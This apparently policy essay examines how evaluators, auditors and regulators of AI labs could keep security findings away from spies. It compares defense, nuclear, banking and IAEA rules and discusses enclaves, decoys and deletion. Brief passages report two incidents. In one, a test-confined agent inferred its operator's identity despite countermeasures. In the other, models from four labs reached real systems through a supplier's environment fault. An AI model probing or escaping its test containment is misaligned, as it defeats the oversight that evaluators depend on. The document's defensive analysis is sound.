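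AISI called all this the first phase, and its reference to "most" evaluations leaves some out. It was also searching its past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody had noticed. In August it was still settling the scope of a planned independent review by METR. The review is a good idea, but it would give METR an account of AISI's weaknesses, which a spy could then try to steal from either organization.

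AISI has long known that its test environments give away information. In April 2026 it reported on its blog that an agent confined in one had worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the timeline of AISI's research, despite countermeasures. A person who broke into the same environment could presumably learn at least as much. In July AISI described using frontier models to search its own research platform for setup mistakes. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, recommends giving test systems few permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. The guidance is about containing agents, but it works equally well against a spy who steals a credential.

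### Irregular: one supplier, four labs

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, hosts environments for testing how well AI models can hack. It was founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs and has about 35 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. A fault in one of Irregular's environments gave models live internet access during tests, and models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then got into real systems. OpenAI said its models had been told they were in a simulation.

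The public heard about the cases separately. Anthropic disclosed its case at the end of July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta a little later and Google on 18 September. Irregular then confirmed that all four came from the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She points out that a single badly configured environment reflects how a supplier was managed, rather than what models can do, as four labs losing control of four models would.

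Nothing public suggests that anyone stole anything from Irregular. The fault let traffic out of a test environment, which doesn't show that outsiders could get in or that the systems holding clients' reports were vulnerable. Irregular told CNBC that no issues remained open. It is unclear what a thief would have found. Irregular hosted the tests, so it may well have held results, transcripts and the means of connecting to unreleased models, but the labs have not said whether it knows anything about how they guard their weights.

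The fault is more informative about detection. Constantin dates the incidents to May, while CyberScoop dates OpenAI's to 29 July, which may be when OpenAI learned of it. If May is right, models connected to outside systems about two months before anyone raised the matter, when Anthropic, a client, noticed signs in its own data and told Irregular. Data theft can also appear on a network as unexpected outgoing connections. A supplier that misses them when a model makes them might also miss them when a spy does, and a spy would try harder to hide.

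When four labs share one supplier, leaks are less frequent but affect more labs at once. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in each year. If the four labs use four different suppliers and the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its files is about 19 percent, and the chance that all four do is about 1 in 160,000. If they share a supplier, both chances are 5 percent. The average number of labs that lose files is the same either way.

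In practice the 5 percent wouldn't stay fixed. A spy who can get four labs' material from one break-in has more reason to attempt it, as with the four vaccine files at EMA. Four clients can pay for better security than one can, but RAND's rough benchmark for SL3 is two dozen security staff, which would be most of Irregular's workforce. For a company this small, I think the extra attention from spies would outweigh the extra money. One advantage of a shared supplier is that it can warn every client at once after a break-in. Irregular appears to have told the affected labs within days of hearing from Anthropic.

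OpenAI said it would review its third-party testing procedures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are still working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. The labs may have few alternatives. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, told CNBC that few organizations have the skills for this work and named METR and Apollo Research as others that do. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide.

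### California: the secrets mostly stay at the lab

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, though the Act doesn't require developers to hire any.

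California lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. The unredacted text stays with the developer, which must keep it for five years, so a spy who broke into California's systems would find only the public version of each framework. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, generally have to send the AI Office an unredacted report.

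California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report from AI developers. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident report has to include little more than a date, the reason the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so it need not contain much that a thief could use.

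The Act also requires the Office to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a "specific need to know," and to protect those reports from unauthorized access. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and others, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to a developer's cybersecurity. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. The Act names no security standard for the Office's precautions, and it doesn't require the Office to tell a lab that someone has taken its reports.

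The definition of an incident covers theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the lab would not have to report the theft to California under this part of the Act. The state would then have no account of how the theft happened for spies to target, but it might also never learn of the theft.

### New York, Illinois and Britain's planned rules

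New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large AI developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers.

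A short reporting deadline can make a report more useful to a thief. A lab has probably fixed the weakness fifteen days after an incident, but after three days it may still be working on it, so a candid report could describe a weakness that remains open. The new office will also be part of a financial regulator, and the OCC's experience suggests that the office's staff email deserves as much protection as the reports.

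Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR adds that no such laws exist, but Illinois' audit law appears to be an exception. Unlike someone who only receives a lab's reports, an auditor has to see evidence that a defense works, such as access lists, logs and test results, and normally keeps some of it to support its opinion. When a state requires audits, private auditors therefore end up holding files about labs' defenses, and the rules for keeping those files matter as much as the rules for the audits.

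Britain also plans to collect reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan announced on 12 October that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details are unsettled. Near-miss reports could be particularly useful to an attacker, since each one describes something that almost worked. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not becoming a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

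### The White House accord

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They made voluntary commitments to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices.

Whichever auditor a company picks would hold any security details. NPR's account of the accord mentions no starting date, no redaction rules and no security requirements for the auditor. A cautious company would write its own requirements into the contract. But "safety practices" is a loose phrase, and an audit could satisfy it without covering the security of model weights. The auditor's files would then be of little interest to spies, but the public would have no outside opinion on whether the weights are secure.

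The accord could also increase concentration. If six companies look for auditors at about the same time in a field of a few dozen organizations, several may well choose the same one. Evaluations are already rushed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days for GPT-6 Astra and got four. The voluntary standard it follows, AEF-1, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Two weeks also leaves very little time for a lab to check a new evaluator's security, or for the evaluator to set up a separate system for the lab's material.

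## Security rules that already bind assessors in other industries

An AI lab that hires an auditor mostly has to decide for itself how secure the auditor should be. In other industries, governments have written security rules for the outsiders who learn an organization's weaknesses. Such rules cover assessors of American defense contractors and nuclear plants, assessors of large European banks, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most of these rules are more specific than Article 78 of the EU's AI Act.

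### Defense contractors: the assessor goes first

The US Defense Department shares sensitive but unclassified information with thousands of suppliers. It used to rely mainly on their own statements that they protected it and checked only some of them, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Under CMMC, private assessor firms inspect many suppliers before they can win contracts. Exostar's *CMMC Level 2 Assessment* dates enforcement from 10 November 2025, and Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) gives an estimate of 8,350 medium and large companies that will need an outside assessment. (Both companies sell compliance services.)

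*CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, in the eCFR, sets the conditions for assessor firms. Before a firm can assess anyone, it must undergo the same kind of assessment itself. Inspectors from DIBCAC, a Defense Department unit, carry it out, so the firm can't hire a competitor that might be lenient. RAND wants an AI lab's suppliers to match the lab's security, and CMMC adds a government check that the assessor's security does match.

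Everyone at the firm who takes part in an assessment, including the person who reviews the assessment's quality, needs a Tier 3 background investigation. They fill in the government's questionnaire for national security positions, but passing the investigation doesn't give them a security clearance. The Defense Department decides what counts as an equivalent check for staff who aren't eligible for a Tier 3 investigation. The firm must also undergo a review of foreign ownership and influence and report any change within 15 business days. If the change is disqualifying, the firm loses its authorization. The body that accredits the firms must get Tier 3 investigations for its own board and IT staff, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

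The firm sends its planning material and final reports to eMASS, a Defense Department database. It must also keep its working papers for six years unless the program office allows otherwise. Keeping them helps with appeals and quality reviews, but a firm that assesses 40 suppliers a year would have 240 sets by the end of the sixth year. Six years is the minimum, though a firm worried about theft would want a limit on how long it keeps the papers.

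The rules for handling evidence are better designed. Government assessors, who examine suppliers at the highest CMMC level, record the name and hash of each file they relied on and upload that list to eMASS, according to another copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. The supplier keeps the files. Private assessors follow the same procedure. The list can settle a later dispute about what the assessor saw, and anyone who steals it gets only names and hashes.

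Vetting the assessors does not, however, protect the final reports, which are still stored together in eMASS. If all 8,350 companies pass through the system, eMASS will hold results for more than twice as many organizations as there were high-risk sites in CISA's chemical portal.

CMMC is too new to have much of a record. In January 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that officials had not effectively implemented the process for authorizing assessor firms. No theft of CMMC findings from an assessor seems to have become public. The section of the CMMC rule on the firms' duties sets no fine for a leak and doesn't require a firm to tell a client about one, though a contract could do both.

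### Nuclear plants: the rules follow the document

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, puts unclassified details of how they are guarded in a category called Safeguards Information. The NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) extended and tightened the rules for protecting it. A notice in the Federal Register (2005) explains that the rules bind anyone who produces, receives or acquires the information, whether or not the NRC has licensed them. A consultant who receives it while auditing a plant therefore has the same duty to protect it as the plant.

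Safeguards Information covers alarm layouts, passwords and the arrival times of armed responders. It also covers the parts of inspection reports and audits that reveal uncorrected weaknesses, according to eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*. Even after a plant fixes a weakness, officials have to consider how publishing it would affect other plants with similar security systems. Two AI labs that use the same cloud provider would have the same problem. Shipping schedules automatically leave the category ten days after the last shipment in a series.

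Anyone who reads the information needs a reason to know it, an FBI criminal history check, and a background check or similar evidence that they are trustworthy. According to the eCFR, the lighter rules for less dangerous materials keep all of these conditions.

Staff must keep paper documents in a locked container with nothing on the outside to show what it holds. They may process the information only on a computer that isn't connected to any network open to unauthorized people, unless the NRC approves another system. If the computer itself isn't locked away, it must start from a removable drive that staff lock up after use. They may make only as many copies as they need, on machines that won't leave a readable image in memory. They may email the information only if they have encrypted it by an approved method and prepared it on a self-contained system. When they no longer need the information,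 they must destroy it, for instance by shredding documents into pieces no more than a quarter of an inch wide.

These rules fill the gap that the chemical program left for electronic files, and they address the OCC's problem with email. If staff obey them, an intruder in an NRC manager's mailbox should find little about any plant's defenses. Compliance is far from certain, though, because an inspector who wants a quick second opinion has to walk to another machine.

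The first page of each document must carry a warning that unauthorized disclosure can lead to civil and criminal sanctions, though the section on handling doesn't list penalty amounts. A private assessor can't create a criminal penalty by contract, so criminal penalties depend on Congress.

Nextgov reported in 2014 that foreign hackers had broken into NRC computers twice in about three years, and an unidentified intruder once. In one case, about 215 employees received emails asking for their login details, and about a dozen responded. The report didn't establish that the hackers had taken Safeguards Information. This fits the idea that keeping such information on a separate computer helps, but an outsider can't tell how strictly staff kept it off the network.

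Secrecy also makes public scrutiny harder. People who take part in a licensing hearing may need Safeguards Information to challenge a plant's security, but the party that created the information makes the initial decision on whether they need to know it. The hearing's presiding officer settles disputes.

### Banks: few people know, and the supervisor can ask for less

TIBER-EU is a framework from the European Central Bank (ECB) for red-team tests on banks' live systems. An EU law called DORA now requires such tests for some financial firms, as Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, explains in its *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements.

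A small control team inside the bank manages the test. The bank's board, the testers, the firm that supplies intelligence on likely attackers, and the authority also know about it. The bank's defenders learn of it only after the active testing ends, mainly to keep the test realistic, since defenders who expect an attack are unusually alert. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the authority may withhold its attestation if the bank wrongly tells its defenders about the test. A bank legally required to be tested would then lack proof that it had complied.

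The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires everyone involved to use a code name for the bank because the findings may describe its weaknesses in detail. A code name helps against an intruder who searches stolen email for a target's name, as FireEye's intruders searched for keywords, but it helps much less against someone who reads the file. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a report about "Project Heron" that mentions the size of the model's weights would probably identify the lab.

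The ECB also wants contracts to require testers to meet security standards at least as strict as the bank's own, and to cover data destruction and notice of breaches. Under the Commission's regulation, testers must securely delete the passwords and keys they captured and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. The bank must check the testers' qualifications, insurance and at least five references. None of these requirements makes anyone inspect the testers' own network, as DIBCAC would, so a bank could never find out whether the testers meet the security standards in their contract.

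The testers give their report to the control team within four weeks of the end of active testing. It sets out every attack in technical detail, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025). The control team passes it to the bank's defenders and to the authority's test managers. The test managers receive the full report unless they ask for a version without sensitive information, such as machine names and internet addresses.

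The authority also gets a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. Even if it omits machine names, the summary has to cover the successful attack routes, the weaknesses and their causes. The plan lists the staff or departments responsible for each repair, like the annex in the fictional Tarnfield file. Of these documents, only the attestation is fairly safe to share, because it gives the dates, the functions tested and the documents the authority examined, but not the findings.

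More authorities may now receive sensitive documents from a bank's test. In the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020), the authority confirmed that it shared nothing about a test without the bank's specific consent. Under the 2025 regulation, foreign authorities that observe a compulsory test also receive the summary and the repair plan. This spares a bank with branches in several countries from repeated tests, but the documents could be stolen from any authority that holds them.

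Britain has run similar tests, called CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participants, also limits knowledge of a test to a small group and requires firms to tell the regulator immediately if they suspect that secrecy has failed. Firms should submit documents unredacted unless otherwise required, but another section of the same guidance, also titled *CBEST Implementation Guide*, calls for them to remove personal data, internet addresses, system names and configuration details first. The regulator's standard contract clauses also let it request every draft and supporting document.

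These instructions are compatible if the regulator routinely takes a trimmed report and asks for more when it has doubts. It needs the power to ask for more because a bank could otherwise remove an embarrassing finding and call it a technical detail. But every such request moves the material most useful to a thief onto the regulator's systems.

CBEST found 469 successful attack tactics in 13 tests, or about 36 per firm, according to a commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*. That figure suggests how much a stolen report could contain. The commentator called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted automated checks to supplement them. Regulators share lessons across the sector without naming firms, in publications such as the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024).

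The ECB's estimates of the work a test requires from a control team of five add up to between about 1,400 and 3,100 hours over some 60 weeks, on top of the testers' fees. Cost is one reason the ECB expects a test only about every three years. No theft of a TIBER-EU or CBEST report seems to have become public, although a bank would have good reason to keep one secret.

### IAEA inspections: reading without taking

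The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors come from many countries, so no single government can vouch for all of them. Its model safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s for countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, therefore lets the agency ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers some design information particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine it on the state's premises instead of sending it to the agency, as long as the inspectors can come back and look again.

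An inspector who returns a year later needs to know that the drawing in the cabinet is the one she saw before. With a joint seal, the state and the agency each seal the cabinet, so neither can open it without the other finding out. The state keeps the drawing, so a thief who breaks into the agency's network in Vienna finds no copy. A hash can likewise show that an electronic file is unchanged without the agency keeping a copy.

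Reading documents only on site makes the inspection harder, because the inspector can't easily compare a drawing with one from another country or show it to a specialist in Vienna. She also leaves with what she remembers and any notes she was allowed to make, so the agency still has some findings to protect.

The agency also needs a state's consent to designate inspectors for that state. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision. A state can use this veto to keep out a suspected spy or an inspector it considers too effective. An AI lab with a veto over individual examiners could use it for either purpose.

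The IAEA's statute requires its staff to keep industrial secrets. The agency can discipline or dismiss someone who doesn't, but staff generally have immunity from national courts for their official work unless the agency waives it. They therefore face a weaker threat of prosecution than an American consultant who leaks a nuclear plant's security plan.

The agency has had breaches of its own. In November 2012 it confirmed that hackers had stolen contact details of experts who worked with it. The details were on an old server that it had already shut down. In October 2013 it said that malicious software had infected some computers in Vienna that visitors used. It said neither incident had compromised its confidential inspection data. Abandoned servers that still hold data are a familiar weakness, but a stolen contact list is much less dangerous than a stolen plant design.

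Leaks after circulation are far more common. News organizations routinely obtain the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran soon after it sends them to member states. A recipient can leak a report without breaking into anything, and the IAEA often can't tell who leaked it.

### What each regime asks of the person holding the findings

| Regime | Vetting | Place of storage | Detail passed on | Penalty |
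|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Government background check; government assesses the firm | Reports in eMASS; working papers at the assessor; evidence at the supplier | Full final report | Loss of authorization |
| Safeguards Information | FBI check, background check and need to know | Locked container or isolated computer | Only to approved readers | Civil and criminal sanctions |
| TIBER-EU and CBEST | Qualifications, references or accreditation | Bank, testers and authority | Summary and repair plan; full report trimmed or supplied on request, depending on the scheme | Contract remedies, loss of accreditation or a withheld attestation |
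| IAEA | Agency recruitment and consent of the state | The most sensitive designs can stay with the state | Conclusions, circulated to member states | Agency discipline; immunity limits prosecution |

CMMC vets assessors most strictly but requires their full reports to go into a central database. The banking regimes check testers' security less thoroughly but let supervisors hold less information. An AI lab could combine the two approaches by hiring a vetted assessor who delivers a trimmed report.

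A lab and its assessor can set many of the rules for handling sensitive material by contract, without a clearance or a treaty. They can agree to use isolated computers, limit copies, exchange hashes, destroy captured passwords and let examiners read some documents only at the lab. They can also agree that the lab will inspect the assessor's systems before handing anything over, though the lab would then be vetting its own assessor.

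Background checks carry over only in part. A private assessor can check references and, in many places, criminal records, but it can't order a Tier 3 investigation or an FBI check without government involvement. The foreign-ownership review would also be awkward, because American labs use foreign testers such as Irregular. A government could run a similar review without granting anyone a clearance, as CMMC does. But the field is so small that disqualifying even a few evaluators would leave the labs with less choice and each remaining firm holding more files.

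A government assessment of the assessor would be easier to copy. It requires a capable agency and a reason for firms to submit. The Pentagon gives firms that reason because it controls the contracts, but the White House accord gives evaluators no comparable one. Criminal penalties need legislation, and contract damages are a poor substitute for them when a small assessor could lose information worth far more than the company itself.

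A treaty matters mainly when one country's authorities want to inspect something in another. A lab can voluntarily let a foreign examiner read a file on site and keep a sealed copy for later, but it could stop next year, or its own government could tell it to stop. The IAEA's agreements bind states to let inspectors return, though Iran still turned some of them away.

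## How an examiner of AI labs could protect its findings

Everyone who keeps a copy of a lab's security file gives a thief another place to steal it from. Some invented numbers show how quickly the risk grows. Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 2 percent chance of getting the file from the lab, 5 percent from a regulator, 5 percent from an auditor and 10 percent from the auditor's subcontractor. The file stays secret only if all four keep it safe, so the chance that the thief gets at least one copy is

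1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.20

The combined risk is about 20 percent, ten times the risk at the lab alone. The subcontractor has the highest figure because it is usually the smallest of the four and the one the lab knows least about. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, cites a report that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor.

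| Change to the example | Chance that a thief gets at least one copy in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
| The lab halves its own risk | 19.6% |
| The subcontractor halves its risk | 16.0% |
| The subcontractor never gets a copy | 11.6% |
| All three outsiders delete their copies after three months | 7.0% |

The lab could spend a fortune on its own security and barely change the total.

The multiplication assumes that the thefts are independent, meaning that a break-in at one holder doesn't make a break-in at another more likely. This fails when holders share suppliers. If the three outsiders all use the same email service, for example, one attack could expose all three. If the individual figures already include that shared risk, some of the thefts coincide and the total is below 20 percent, and as low as about 12 percent if a single attack accounts for all of them. If the figures leave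 it out, a 3 percent risk at the email service raises the total to about 23 percent.

### When a holder becomes worth attacking

The percentages also depend on how many labs' files a holder has. Suppose an attack on an examiner costs three times what one lab's file is worth to the thief. Three files would only cover the cost, so the attack is worthwhile once the examiner holds four, or seven if it works only half the time. Intelligence services don't calculate this way, but they have a limited number of skilled people and presumably send them where one success brings the most.

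Banks have made this argument about their own regulators. SIFMA, a securities industry association, and three other trade groups wrote to the US Treasury secretary that federal agencies' systems are attractive targets because they are "concentrated repositories" of many firms' secrets (SIFMA, 2025). The groups also complained that examiners sent an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and 75 to 100 more during it, and that 25 percent duplicated other agencies' requests. They have an interest in lighter examinations, but a duplicate request creates another copy of the information without giving the government anything new, so dropping it would weaken oversight very little.

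### Reading at the lab

Examiners could protect sensitive documents by taking fewer copies of them. American bank regulators moved toward this after the OCC breach. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026), banks identify the requested documents they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and details of specific weaknesses. Examiners then consider reading them on site or on the bank's own systems, or accepting redacted or summarized versions.

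SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) describes how a bank could show documents to an examiner by sharing a screen or by hosting them in an application that records every view and restricts copying, downloading and printing. For AI labs, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests lending auditors monitored devices or adopting the "clean room" used in company mergers, an isolated environment where a separate team reads confidential material. That team stays out of decisions in which knowing the material would create a conflict of interest.

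An examiner's login to the lab's systems is also worth stealing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defense think tank RUSI, lists stolen credentials and persistent access among seven risks of letting outsiders evaluate models. Its remedies include access that expires. The invented assessor at Tarnfield, which kept red-team account 07 open between tests, could have closed it and opened a new one in April.

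The main drawback of reading documents at the lab is that the examiner has to use the lab's equipment. A lab that records which pages she opens can guess what she suspects. It could also show her an edited document, and she would have trouble proving it later. She and the lab could both sign a hash of each document when she reads it, but if the lab's computer calculates the hash, she still has to trust the lab. She needs her own device that calculates the hash and stores only that.

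Appeals are also harder, because if the lab disputes a finding a year later, the examiner has only notes and a hash, while the lab has the document. Bank examiners can still take a document for the official record with their superiors' approval. An examiner of AI labs could instead write into its contracts that if the lab can't produce a file matching the signed hash, whoever decides the dispute accepts the examiner's account of the document. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar rule, that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

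Some parts of a lab may be too sensitive for an examiner even to visit. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe a precedent from nuclear inspections called the "black box." A state can have the IAEA draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Routine inspections normally stay outside the boundary, but inspectors still account for the nuclear material that crosses it. A lab could similarly let an examiner measure all the traffic leaving the machines that store its weights without showing her how they are arranged. She might notice a large copy going out over the network, but not that a contractor could walk out with a disk.

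### Reporting a verdict

An examiner can also read everything but write down very little. It might report only that Tarnfield meets SL3 in all but one respect and has agreed on a date for fixing the exception. A thief who stole the report would learn that a gap exists but not where it is. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, half-seriously calls this "laundering" private evidence into conclusions that an auditor can share.

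If an examiner publishes only its verdict, readers can't check the reasoning and have to trust the examiner. An examiner that relies on the labs for access has to "stay on their good side," according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so its favorable verdicts are weaker evidence without the reasoning behind them. Without the published working, nobody can re-score an old verdict when the standard changes.

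SIFMA wants banks to go further and share security information in spoken briefings wherever possible. It acknowledges that the examiner's notes would then need protecting. Those notes are likely to contain the worst problems she heard about, without the context needed to check them. SIFMA would also keep red-team results, detailed network diagrams and data center locations inside the bank, though its summary table limits this to cases where a thief could do significant damage. A supervisor who accepted that rule would have to judge a bank's defenses without seeing the results of the most realistic test of them.

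The regulators did not accept it. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* notes that their statement doesn't let a bank simply withhold what an examiner asks for, and gives the bank no right enforceable in court. How well the statement works will depend on how readily individual examination teams agree to read information without taking it away.

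### Machines that neither side can look into

Some findings have to be written down. An examiner can do this on a computer with no network connection, as the American nuclear regulator generally requires for its sensitive files. This makes the work slower and lonelier, and an examiner facing a deadline may be tempted to retype a paragraph into an email.

A more ambitious option is the secure enclave, a protected area of a chip whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons. Google didn't want to hand over the model's weights, and MLCommons didn't want Google to see the questions, because a developer could train its model on them.

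The chip's maker builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. When the enclave starts, the system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the hardware signs the results. Each party compares those hashes with the ones it expects, which it can calculate by rebuilding the software from public source code. If they match, the parties send in their encrypted material. The enclave runs only code that both have approved. Either party may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator gets overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

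A security examiner could use the same method to run a program over a lab's access lists. She might learn, for example, that eleven accounts can read the weights, but not whose accounts they are. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor for this kind of hardware. In one example, the audit found no execution logs to support a claim that some software worked.

Enclaves reduce the number of parties an examiner has to trust, but some remain. Trask and colleagues say that defeating the protection would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude, or the chip's secrets to leak. In their pilot the enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the company whose model was under test was also the cloud provider, and MLCommons' protection rested largely on the chip makers. Enclaves are also vulnerable to technical attacks. *Agentic Witnessing* warns that an outsider may infer what an enclave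 is processing from its power use or from how long it takes to produce each word. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a similar proposal for safety benchmarks, cites research on breaking such protected machines with malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its current task to handle another.

A bigger limitation for an examiner of weight security is that an enclave can prove which program read a file, but not that the file describes the lab's real network. The lab chose what to put in the file. The program also checks only what someone thought to have it check, whereas a person walking through a data center might notice a door propped open.

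### A separate compartment for each lab

An examiner with several clients can give each lab its own team, machines and encryption keys. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a commercial reason to do this, since labs that share an auditor may worry about their secrets reaching one another. This separation helps against spies only if each lab's compartment is hard to get into.

In the pooling example, the attack cost as much as three files were worth, so it became worthwhile once the examiner served four labs. Suppose that cost now gets the thief into only the first compartment, and each compartment holds one lab's file. If each further compartment costs the thief half a file's worth, the attack becomes worthwhile at six labs. If each costs a whole file's worth, the attack is never worthwhile, however many labs the examiner serves. Separate folders on one server add almost nothing to the thief's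 cost, because an administrator's account opens them all. Separate machines with separate administrators come much closer to adding a whole file's worth per compartment.

Isolating the teams prevents the examiner from comparing labs. Four labs might rely on the same faulty product, and each team could report it as a small local problem. One person could collect every team's answers to a standard set of questions, but a table showing which lab fails which question is the kind of pooled file the isolation was meant to prevent. A safer substitute is to send questions out to the teams. When a supplier announces a flaw, or one team finds one, the examiner asks every team to check its own lab and warn that lab directly, so nobody has to assemble the table. This won't catch a pattern that no single team finds suspicious.

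### Waiting for the repair, then deleting

A finding loses most of its value to a thief once the lab fixes the weakness. An examiner can therefore leave the details at the lab until then, and give the regulator only the number of open weaknesses, how serious they are and when each repair is due. Anyone who steals the regulator's files would then get mostly details of weaknesses that have already been fixed.

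But the regulator can't tell whether a due date is reasonable without knowing what the lab is repairing, and the lab may find it convenient to leave a repair unfinished. A deadline helps with both problems because the regulator gets the details if the lab misses it. The deadline might be a week for a missing software update and a few months for a badly designed login system. Weaknesses that will last for years are harder to handle because they are the most useful to a spy, but the regulator also most needs to understand them, since someone has to decide whether the lab should keep operating with them.

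Deletion limits how long the remaining copies are exposed. If all four holders in the opening example kept the file for five years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 68 percent. SIFMA recommends agreeing in writing, before any transfer, on how long the regulator will keep each document and whether it will return or destroy the document afterward. If the parties can't yet set a date, they should schedule times to review the question and name who is responsible for disposal. The agreement also has to cover backups and email, because deleting the official copy achieves little if other copies remain there.

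An examiner who has deleted last year's report may not notice that the same weakness has come back. She could keep a one-line description of each past weakness and a hash of the full report, while leaving the report itself with the lab. Those records are enough to spot a repeat and, if the lab still has the report, usually enough to reopen an old dispute.

### Decoys

An examiner can plant a false document in each lab's folder and include in it a detail that appears nowhere else, such as the login for an account that doesn't exist. The lab's security team watches for anyone trying that login, and a single attempt shows that someone has read the folder. If the regulator's copy and the auditor's copy name different accounts, the attempt also shows which copy leaked.

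A decoy login won't trigger an alert if the thief reads the folder but never tries it, and a careful intelligence service might test only what it can confirm elsewhere. Decoys are better at catching a criminal who bought the file. They also put false statements in the examiner's own records. A new employee might report the invented account as a real weakness, or a lawyer might cite it in an appeal to argue that nothing in the folder is reliable. The examiner has to keep a list of its decoys where someone who steals the folders can't reach it.

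### Testing the examiner

These measures do little unless someone checks that the examiner follows them. In their 2025 letter, SIFMA and the other trade groups proposed that the regulators' most experienced bank examiners also review the regulators' own systems. For private auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors," a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Its main purpose would be to keep audits honest and thorough, but it could also make good security a condition of accreditation.

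Strict security requirements would be hardest to meet for the firms that know the most about AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares possible reviewers and rates AI evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise but medium on handling sensitive information. It rates accounting firms and security audit firms high on handling sensitive information but low on AI expertise. These ratings are judgments, and the paper's examples of security audit firms include Mandiant, which had tools stolen in 2020, when it was called FireEye.

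Evaluation firms may not be able to afford to catch up. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If a security employee costs $200,000 a year, RAND's benchmark of two dozen employees would cost $4.8 million a year, equal to the fees from 8 to 16 such audits. Labs or governments could pay for the security directly or lend a firm a secure place to work, though the firm would then be somewhat less independent.

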